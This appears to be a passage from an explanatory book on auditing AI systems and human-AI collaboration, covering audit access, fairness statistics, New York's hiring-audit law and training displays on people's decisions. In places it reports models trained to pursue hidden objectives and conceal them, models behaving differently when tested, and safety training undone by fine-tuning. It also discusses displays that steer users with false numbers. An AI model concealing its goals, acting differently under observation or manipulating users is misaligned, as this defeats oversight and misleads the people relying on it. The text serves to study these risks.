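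### What each kind of access lets an auditor claim

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access to a system. The table adds the case of an auditor who has only the company's published documents.

| What the auditor has | What she can establish | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the company claims | Whether the claims are true of the system in use |
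| Queries | How the system responds to the inputs she tries | How it responds to other inputs, and why |
| Training data, code and internal test results | Where the data are thin or biased, and what shortcuts the developers took | How the finished model behaves |
| The model's internal workings | What information the model holds, and how it fails under the strongest attacks | How the developers made their choices, or how people use the model |

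*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum for a useful audit, because queries produce evidence about the system itself. An auditor could send a lender's model the same application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and see whether the answer changes.

Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but explain why they aren't enough. Nobody can try every possible input, so the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought of. A company that knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. Queries also can't show which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses all 100 dangerous requests in a test, the refusals may come from a filter in front of the model, and another company that builds on the same model may not have that filter.

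Auditors who examine the training data can find faults that they would miss if they only queried the model. For example, an auditor who sees the lender's data can notice that it covers only the loans the lender made. Casper and colleagues cite auditors who found child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets.

Internal access allows stronger tests. An auditor who can see the model's gradient knows which small change to an input would alter the output most, so she can find failures much faster than by trial and error. She can also train the model a little further to check whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Developers often train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of examples can almost entirely undo this.

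Internal access can sometimes also support a claim that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for flattery in its conversations. With internal access, she can test whether anything inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing does, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. These methods are imperfect, and a failed search may mean the auditor looked in the wrong place.

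A 2025 experiment suggests that auditors are more likely to find a hidden objective when they have more access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the planted objective was. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the objective, and the team that could only send queries did not. Only one team had such limited access, so skill or luck may explain part of the difference. The exercise was also built around a planted fault, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is one to find.

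Companies object that giving auditors deeper access could lead to leaks of their models. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. A company can run the auditor's analysis on its own computers and return only the results, or let her develop her tests on a mock version of the model. She can also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues think such measures, backed by contracts and penalties, could make auditors no riskier than the company's own employees, though the software for remote access still needs work.

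### How many cases an audit needs

Good access doesn't help an auditor who has too few cases. Suppose a lender approves 80% of one group and 70% of another. Samples from two groups rarely have exactly the same approval rate even when the lender treats both alike, so the auditor has to decide how big a difference to take seriously. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and requires an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). For approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people she needs in each group is about:

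n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For rates of 80% and 70%, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people per group. For rates of 80% and 75%, it is about 1,090. Halving the gap between the rates nearly quadruples the number of people needed.

This makes it hard to audit how a model treats small minorities. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, an auditor needs about 14,500 applications to find 290 of its members, and few employers or lenders' branches receive that many.

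Paired queries need fewer cases because everything except the name stays the same. If the model approves only the man in 11% of pairs and only the woman in 1%, about 90 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point gap. But a paired test detects only the effect of what the auditor changed. A model that ignores names but gives part-time workers lower scores would pass, even if more women than men work part-time. Hilgard describes the same problem with postcodes, which can stand in for race. An auditor therefore needs the lender's real decisions as well as her own queries.

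An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor who wants good news can try several datasets until she finds one in which the tool looks fair. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call this risk "discrimination-hacking" in *Auditing the Audits*. Fixing the data and the comparisons in advance prevents both problems.

### When two audits disagree

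Auditors with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, the commercial risk score mentioned earlier, using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The software had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that rating did reoffend.

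Both sets of figures are correct, and simple arithmetic shows how. In the Broward records, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in each group, a score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The table applies this score to 1,000 people from each group.

| | Group where 51% reoffend | Group where 39% reoffend |
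|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 306 | 234 |
| Others flagged | 204 | 156 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 204 of 490 (42%) | 156 of 610 (26%) |

The general formula is:

F = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

F is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders who are flagged. If v and t are the same for both groups but p differs, F must differ too, unless everyone flagged reoffends. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this result in 2016, and Chouldechova proved a closely related one. When two groups have different rates of the outcome and prediction is imperfect, no score can satisfy all three kinds of equality at once.

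Hilgard takes the dispute as evidence that one party can clear an algorithm that violates another party's idea of fairness, and notes that the right definition of fairness depends on how the algorithm is used. If a wrong flag can keep a harmless person in jail, the share of non-reoffenders flagged seems the most important figure. If the score decides who gets a place on a support programme, the share of people in need who are identified may matter more. An auditor should choose and defend a criterion before calculating anything, and publish the counts so that others can apply their own criteria.

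The records are also open to dispute. They count people as reoffenders if the police caught and charged them again, so the uneven patrols described earlier can make p too high for one group. Neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's corrects for this.

### What feature-importance explanations show

An auditor may also want to know why a model treats people as it does. For models too complicated to read, two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction.

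LIME takes one case, such as a refused applicant, and makes many copies of it with some features altered. It runs the model on each copy, then fits a weighted sum to the predictions, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. If the largest weight is on debt, LIME reports debt as the main reason for the refusal. The sum approximates how the model behaves for cases close to that applicant, and it may not hold for others.

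SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with the model's average prediction for a set of comparison cases, then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders, or estimates that average. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the starting average.

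SHAP can explain one prediction in several ways, depending on the comparison case. Suppose a model approves only people with both a steady job and low debt, and an applicant has both. If the comparison case has neither, whichever feature SHAP reveals last gets the credit, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature half. If the comparison case has a steady job and high debt, the low debt gets all the credit. Both explanations are correct for their comparison cases, so an auditor can't interpret the result without knowing which case the software used.

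A simple summary fitted to a model's decisions can also be nearly accurate and still hide the reason for them. Suppose a model refuses the 200 of 1,000 applicants who come from one district and accepts the rest. Of the 200, 190 hold a certain store card, and so do 20 of the other 800. The rule "refuse people with the store card" matches the model on 970 of the 1,000 decisions. A company could present that rule as the explanation, and an auditor might never ask about the district. Hilgard cites research showing that many explanations can fit a model about equally well, and that some of them make it look fairer than it is.

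The altered copies cause another difficulty because they can describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The training data contain no such people, so training doesn't determine how the model should treat them. Two models that agree on every real applicant can differ on these cases, and Hilgard shows that they can then get different explanations. The tools also need careful adjustment. She cites a study in which such tools did not help trained data scientists find many common faults in models.

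Developers can also deliberately make these explanations mislead an auditor. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in 2020 with discriminatory models whose explanations hid the discrimination. Language models may behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour during an audit is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What auditors can ask for instead

An explanation is still useful as a lead. If SHAP suggests that a lender's model relies on postcode, the auditor can send it the same applications with different postcodes and count how many decisions change. This tests the model directly instead of relying on a simplified account of it. Changing the postcode alone can create unrealistic applications, so she should use combinations of postcode and other details that occur in the lender's files.

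She can also ask for a random sample of last month's decisions, taken from the lender's logs on a date she chooses. This is harder for the lender to prepare for than a test set it supplies itself. She needs the number of people in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the version of the model that made each decision. Without the version, nobody can tell whether her findings apply to the model the lender runs now.

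When the stakes are high enough, an auditor could ask why the company needs a complicated model. Hilgard reports that advocates of simple models believe these can usually match complicated ones, although finding a good simple model often takes much more work. An auditor can see how a short scoring formula reaches a score, but the formula still needs testing for its effects on different groups.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to publish what access they had and what methods they used, since readers can't judge the results otherwise. A finding of no bias is much weaker evidence after 200 queries than after a full examination of the data and the model.

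### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An auditor who finds a fault may not be free to report it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outside organisations assessed the most capable AI systems at the end of 2025. Participation was voluntary, and most assessors could use the systems only as ordinary customers can. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and companies could influence when the work happened, what it covered and what became public. Some companies' reports mentioned outside testers without naming them.

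In financial accounting, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues trace failures such as Enron and Wirecard to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI auditor depends on the company it audits for access as well as payment, so it can lose both if it writes a harsh report.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The public could read a summary with sensitive details removed, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report. Brundage and colleagues also want to explore other ways of paying auditors, but have not settled on a design.

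They also propose four levels of assurance that show how far readers can rely on an audit. The first describes the best current practice. The second requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. One of the few audits they place at the first level is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems.

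Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. The comparison with accounting doesn't depend on their interest, but the paper's view that private firms should do most of the work deserves more scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that governments struggle to keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace. Private firms may avoid those problems, but relying on them brings back the problem of who pays the auditor.

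### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has tried to make audits compulsory through Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use certain automated tools to score or select candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law requiring companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

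The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a guideline called the four-fifths rule. With groups this small, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the auditor could not tell from this result whether the tool discriminates.

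New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing score for bias audits. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results. New York State strengthened its own law against discriminatory effects in December 2025, so an employer that ignores a bad result may still face a lawsuit.

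For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) shows that this measure can miss bias, because it ignores how far above or below the median each candidate scores. Among 100 men and 100 women, for example, 50 of each could score above the median while men took all of the top 20 places. The shares would be equal, giving an impact ratio of 1, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

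Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits and found 116, in 44 reports published by early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although most large companies use software to track applicants.

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits that lacked the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
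| Audits with no date for the tool's first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Audit reports based on artificial test data | 16% |

Missing data can change the result. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 in 140, for an impact ratio of 0.57. If all 40 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.14. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that it is extreme to assume every missing person belongs to one group. When they assumed that the missing people resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

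In at least one audit, the auditor generated the applicants' scores in the test data with a random number function. Random scores come out about the same for every group, so an audit like that would find little or no bias in any tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format. They recommend keeping old versions because some employers replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address.

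The small number of published audits doesn't mean that many employers broke the law. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers their tools that an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, had more success. Its staff checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the office called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The agency has since gained staff and money, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities.

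The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo audits of their compliance with the act. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that such laws are often vague about what auditing an AI system means. New York's law is more precise than most but still let an auditor submit random numbers.

### Audits by ordinary users

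Official audits mostly examine uses that regulators already worry about, such as hiring. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) instead samples everyday activities, looks for differences in how language models treat people, and asks which of those differences people consider important. Auditors can't decide which differences to pursue from impact ratios alone, because people may care more about a small gap in medical advice than a large one in film recommendations.

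*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes two tools that help people without technical training take part in audits. With IndieLabel, a person rates how abusive a small number of comments seem. The software estimates how that person would rate the rest, using the ratings of people with similar views, and shows where a company's model gives different ratings. A single user can therefore audit a whole dataset from her own point of view, though most of the ratings attributed to her are estimates. WeAudit guides groups of users through finding, discussing and reporting faults in image generators. In a field study lasting several weeks, its users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and AI practitioners said they could act on the reports.

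In user audits, as in public red-teaming events, people choose what to look at, so the results can show that a fault exists and who minds it, but not how often it occurs. An auditor can let users find a fault and then measure its frequency in a random sample.

### AI help for auditors

The same paper tested whether AI could make inexperienced auditors more effective. Its 71 participants, all students on one university course, tried to make a shopping chatbot fail in two 12-minute sessions, one with AI help and one without. In the assisted session, one program suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. As described earlier, the average success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Thirty participants did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success in either session.

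With AI help, participants also tried more kinds of attack, an average of 3.3 compared with 2.5 without it. But the unaided group as a whole had already tried every kind, so the software spread known ideas to more people but did not introduce new ones. Some participants noticed that they began to imitate its suggestions.

Participants relied heavily on the AI's judgement of the results. The program flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted turns, and participants recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those. They submitted 150 of the 160 software-drafted reports unedited. By the paper's measure, only 51 of the 310 attacks succeeded, so the program either used a much looser definition of failure or was often wrong. Participants also rated 43% of assisted turns as high or critical risk, compared with 14% of unaided ones. The assisted session used all three programs together, so the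 experiment can't show how much of that rise came from the flags.

Professional auditors might check more carefully than students in a 12-minute classroom exercise, who have little reason to question the software. But the physicians and radiologists described earlier had more expertise than the students and still accepted wrong advice. An auditor's mistake can also affect more cases than a case reviewer's, because the company may use the audit report to decide what to repair or whether to release the system.

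The system recorded the auditor's and the program's judgements separately and showed practitioners the cases where they differed. This helps only if auditors disagree with the program when they should. As with case reviewers, having auditors record a verdict before they see the program's would show their own view. The company also needs to check the program against conversations that several people have judged independently. Practitioners who tried the system similarly wanted to test and maintain the auditing program as they would any other AI system.

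## People the model is trained to work with

Unlike an auditor, who judges a finished model, a *collaborator* influences a model's training, because the developers judge each version by the decisions a person makes with its help. A lender that treated its loan officers as collaborators would record which loans they approved after seeing the model's output, check which borrowers repaid, and change the output until the officers made better decisions.

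### Two training objectives

As described earlier, training for a collaborator minimizes the pipeline loss instead of the loss on the model's own predictions. For a case x with true outcome y, the two objectives are:

| What the training improves | Objective |
|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | minimize over f: E[ℓ(y, f(x))] |
| The person's decisions | minimize over φ: E[ℓ(y, h(φ(x)))] |

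In the second formula, φ turns the application into what the officer sees on her screen, and h again describes how she turns that into a decision. The output φ(x) can be a prediction, a chart or a summary, as long as it helps her decide better.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a simple version of h, in which the person either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the case alone. An earlier example showed that the less accurate of two models can be the better partner in this setup. Suppose, with new invented figures, that an officer accepts every confident prediction and decides the other cases herself with 75% accuracy.

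| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident cases out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Model's accuracy on those | 96% | 95% |
| Model's accuracy on the rest | 80% | 45% |
| Model alone, all cases | 88% | 85% |
| Model and officer together | 85.5% | 91% |

With A, the officer decides 50 cases on which the model would have been right 80% of the time, so the pair does worse than the model by itself. With B, she decides only 20 cases, on which the model is right less than half the time, and the pair does better than either of them alone. B's poor accuracy on those 20 cases doesn't affect the lender's decisions because nobody uses its predictions for them.

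The choice also depends on the officer's accuracy. If she gets a fraction *a* of the cases she decides right, the pair gets 48 + 50*a* right with A and 76 + 20*a* with B, so A is the better partner when *a* is above about 93%. A lender might want one model for an expert and another for trainees. Bansal and colleagues include the person's skill and the cost of mistakes in their measure of a team's performance.

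Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models*, reserve the word "collaboration" for an equal partnership with two-way communication and shared decisions, and call any work towards a shared goal "cooperation". By that standard, an officer who reads a chart is not collaborating with it. Hilgard's classification instead depends on the training objective. The officer is a collaborator if the lender trained the chart on her decisions, but a chatbot user is not if the developers never measure how users' decisions turn out.

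### Training a display on people's decisions

Training adjusts a model by calculating how a small change in each of its numbers would alter the loss. To do this for the pipeline loss, the software would have to calculate how a small change on the screen alters the officer's decision, and her mind is not a formula. Hilgard's method, "mind composed with machine", gets round this with a network that temporarily stands in for her. (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, had called an earlier version "Man Composed with Machine".) It works as follows:

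1. A network φ turns each case into a short list of numbers z, and a fixed drawing program turns z into a picture.
2. People see the pictures for a sample of past cases, and the researchers record their decisions a.
3. A second network, ĥ, learns to predict a from z.
4. The software holds ĥ fixed and adjusts φ to lower the average of ℓ(y, ĥ(φ(x))).
5. The new φ produces new pictures, and the process returns to step 2 until people's decisions stop improving.

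ĥ learns from what people decided, right or wrong, and φ learns from what actually happened. If officers tend to approve applications whose chart slopes upwards, ĥ learns to predict this, and step 4 then makes the charts of reliable borrowers slope upwards. Step 2 has to be repeated because ĥ has only learned how people react to the earlier charts. ĥ doesn't have to imitate officers exactly, as long as it shows which changes to φ will improve their decisions.

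The method assumes that h stays fixed, or that people have finished getting used to the display. It also needs people to make new decisions in every round, on past cases whose outcomes the lender already knows.

### Tests with real and simulated people

Hilgard tested the method twice with real people and once with simulated ones. In the first test, each case was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions. From one angle the points formed an X or an O, and from most others they looked like noise. The network φ chose the angle for a flat scatterplot. Twelve computer science students labelled 15 plots in each of five rounds, with retraining between rounds. Their accuracy was 68% in the first round, when the angle was random, and 91% in the fifth, when three quarters of the students labelled every plot correctly.

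Practice explains little of this, because students who had already completed a full set of rounds did only three points better when they started again from a random angle. A computer classifier could label every cloud correctly from the starting angle, which people found unreadable, so a display that suits a machine can be useless to a person. But the researchers built the clouds so that a good angle existed, and real data may not have one.

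In the second test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made about 6,000 decisions about past loans from the online lender Lending Club. They saw the main facts of each application beside a realistic face, whose expression varied in ten ways, such as happiness, trustworthiness and the direction of the eyes. The face represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant, and the researchers turned away anyone who failed a quiz on this point. They chose a face because people read expressions quickly and an expression can convey several pieces of information at once. Half the loans were good and half were bad, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

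| Who decided, and with what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People with the application data only | 57.5% |
| People with the data and the face, after six rounds | 69% |
| People with the data and the predicted chance of repayment | 70% |
| The model alone | 73% |

To test whether the face was only a smile for yes and a frown for no, Hilgard swapped faces among applications for which ĥ predicted the same decision. Accuracy fell, so the expressions conveyed more than a yes or no. Among people who saw the face, 83% said they had used the data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the predicted number.

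That is some evidence that the face left people more room to think, though it rests on their own reports. They were no more accurate with the face than with a single number, which a lender could provide without thousands of training decisions. Hilgard had not expected the face to improve on the number, because online workers usually follow predictions anyway. Professional loan officers, who more often override predictions, would be a better test, but they did not take part.

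In the third test, simulated doctors estimated the risk to patients arriving at an emergency department. A patient's true risk was the sum of 1 point for diabetes, 1 for cardiovascular disease, and 0 to 3 for how long the patient had waited before coming in. Only the doctor knew about the delay. The model was given the two illnesses, race and income. To represent unequal access to care, the simulated data linked race and income to longer delays, so a model trained in the ordinary way used them as rough substitutes for the delay. On its own, this model correctly classified 89.0% of patients as high or low risk.

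| Simulated doctor | With the ordinary model | With a model trained for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the delay | 67.4% | 100% |
| Tends to add it if the model gives race and income little weight | 89.4% | 100% |
| The same, but knows only whether the delay was long or short | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Never adds it | 89.1% | 89.1% |

With the ordinary model, the doctor who always adds the delay counts it twice, once through the model's use of race and income and again from her own knowledge. For the doctor in the second row, the method learned to use only the two illnesses and left the delay to her. The training data did not include the delay, but it did include each patient's true risk. A patient with diabetes alone and a risk of 3 must have had a delay of 2, so ĥ could approximate what the doctor would have known.

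This was the only one of the three tests in which the pair outperformed the machine, and its human decisions were simulated. Hilgard used simulation because non-experts would have struggled to improve on the model's predictions even with extra information. The result shows what the objective can achieve if doctors behave like one of the formulas.

### Why two good judges can make a worse pair

*Complementarity* means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. The simplest way to achieve it would be a fixed rule for combining their opinions, such as following whichever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no such rule can guarantee complementarity.

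Peng and colleagues assume that the person and the machine each give a calibrated probability. A rule takes the two probabilities and answers yes or no. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the weaker of the two, whatever the cases. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain.

An invented set of 24 loan applications shows how a sensible rule can fail.

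| Applications | Officer's estimate of repayment | Model's estimate | Number that repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 3 |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 3 |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 0 |
| 7 | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 7 | 30% | 0% | 0 |

Both the officer and the model are calibrated. The officer gave 60% to five applicants, three of whom repaid, and 30% to ten, three of whom repaid. The model's figures are the same. If each approves everyone above 50%, each gets 19 of the 24 right. A rule that follows whichever is more confident refuses all six applicants who would repay, since 30% is further from 50% than 60% is, and gets 18 right. Averaging the two estimates gives those six 45%, so it refuses them too.

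Neither estimate alone shows that every applicant in the first two rows repaid. Records that pair the two estimates would show it, and a rule trained on those records could get all 24 right. Peng and colleagues identify such joint data as one of two conditions under which combining opinions works. The other is that the opinions are independent, as when jurors reach verdicts separately, but nobody can guarantee this for an officer and a model that read the same file. Learning to defer relies on joint data, and so does Hilgard's method, because each round pairs people's decisions with known outcomes.

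The exception for certainty suggests a more modest arrangement, in which one party decides and the other overrules only obvious errors. If the officer decides the 24 applications except where the model gives a 0% chance, she gets 21 right. An estimate of 95% is not enough to overrule, because it may be far too high in the very cases where the other party disagrees.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a rule will fail in practice. It also assumes that judges are calibrated, and people often aren't. An officer who sees a prediction before deciding has to combine it with her own judgment in her head, usually without records of when the model was right and she was wrong.

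### How often pairs beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

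| Pair compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Almost none of the studies in the second analysis were in the first, which makes the agreement between the analyses more convincing.

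In the 2024 analysis, the result depended strongly on who was better to start with. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, the pair fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues compare two of the three tasks that one group of researchers tested with the same design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
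| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The medical trials described earlier are consistent with this, since doctors with AI did not reliably beat the software alone. If this is right, there will be fewer tasks on which a person who only checks the answer can add anything as models improve. The 2026 figure is lower than the 2024 one, but the intervals overlap too much to show a decline.

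In 2024, pairs did worse than the better partner alone on decisions (g = −0.27) and better on creative work such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), though the creative gain could be chance because it rests on only 34 results. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments divided the work into separate parts in advance. By 2026, with more such experiments to compare, dividing the work was associated with better results, whether pairs were compared with the person alone or with the better partner. Those comparisons are exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

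Language models did most of the 2026 analysis, including finding papers, deciding which to include and extracting the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second model, from another company, agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include based on their full text. The main result shrinks to −0.20 but stays negative without the eight most unusual experiments.

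A bigger limit is that few studies can show whether the person improved on the AI's work, because that requires measuring the AI alone. Of the 451 experiments that compared pairs with people alone, only 54 also measured the AI alone. Company records usually have the same gap. The software company described earlier, for example, had no measure of what its AI tools would have produced without its developers.

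A person working with AI does not always have to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone for the pairing to be worthwhile. Natarajan and colleagues distinguish systems in which AI decides with human help from systems in which a person decides with AI help, which they call "AI-in-the-loop". They put fraud detection in the first group and investment advice in the second. If the law or the client requires a human adviser, the useful test is whether she and her clients do better with the AI than without it. If the software could legally do the job alone, an employer should also ask what the person adds.

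### How people divide work with a chatbot

Experiments fix the division of work in advance, whereas chatbot users choose it as they go. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's software labelled the conversations and passed on only grouped results.

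The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. In 18%, the AI worked alone or with little human input. That share was 59% for requests for presentation slides and 5% for requests for personal medical guidance. Among conversations with a definite task, 56% involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or carried high stakes. About half of all conversations hit some obstacle, such as a vague request that the AI misread. In those conversations, when people challenged the AI's reasoning, the result was productive 82% of the time.

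People substantially adapted the AI's output in 46% of trivial conversations and 60% of consequential ones, but in only 52% of those with the highest stakes. In that last group, the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues describe this in their results as people examining the output closely before relying on it, but warn in their conclusions that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. The grouped data don't show which reading is right, because an explanation can help someone disagree with the AI or persuade them to accept its output.

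The researchers also checked the software's labels against their own on only ten conversations per category. Agreement started at 56%, and they rewrote the software's instructions until all ten matched. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because the researchers tested the final instructions on the same conversations they had used to write them. Even ten correct labels on new conversations would show only that accuracy was probably above 74%. The study covers only the consumer chat service, where a person has to type something to begin, and leaves out Anthropic's products for more independent work. It records who steered but doesn't measure how good the result was.

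### When adapting to a person becomes steering her

The pipeline loss has no term for how a display produces a decision. If frightening faces stopped officers from approving bad loans, showing them would lower the loss. In the loan experiment, the first faces were random, and people who saw them did worse than people with no advice. The expressions influenced people's decisions even when the faces carried no information.

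Suppose a loan officer underestimates self-employed applicants' chance of repaying by 10 points. For an applicant with an 80% chance, a display trained on her decisions could show 90%, which she would reduce to the correct 80%. The pipeline loss would fall, but the number on her screen would be false. It would also be dangerous for a colleague without her bias to use the same display, because he would take the 90% at face value. If she found out, she would probably discount the next number further, and h would change. The lender could instead show 80% and tell her that she tends to underestimate this group. That gives her the same correction and lets her disagree with it.

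Hilgard sets two conditions that would rule out the false number. People should join such a system knowing its methods and goals, and its displays must be faithful to the data and not mislead anyone. She also notes that a system has to learn people's biases before it can correct them, and that this information can harm those people if someone mishandles it. A record of an officer's weaknesses would help train her display, but her employer could also use it to decide whether to keep her.

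A display that shows only accurate facts can still serve the wrong goal. Hilgard's method assumes that the person wants to minimize the same loss as the designer. Suppose a lender earns £1,000 from a borrower who repays easily and £1,500, including late fees, from one who struggles but eventually pays. A loan officer might want to refuse the second borrower for his own good. If the lender trained the display to maximize profit, the same five steps would select and order accurate facts to get her to approve him. She would need to know what the display was trained to achieve to judge whether it was helping her.

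### Machines that are unsure of the goal

In an *assistance game*, the machine's goal comes from the person instead of the designer. The two act in turn or together and share one reward. The person knows what the reward depends on, but the machine starts with only a range of possibilities and has to learn which is right from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits earlier work by Fern and colleagues in 2014.

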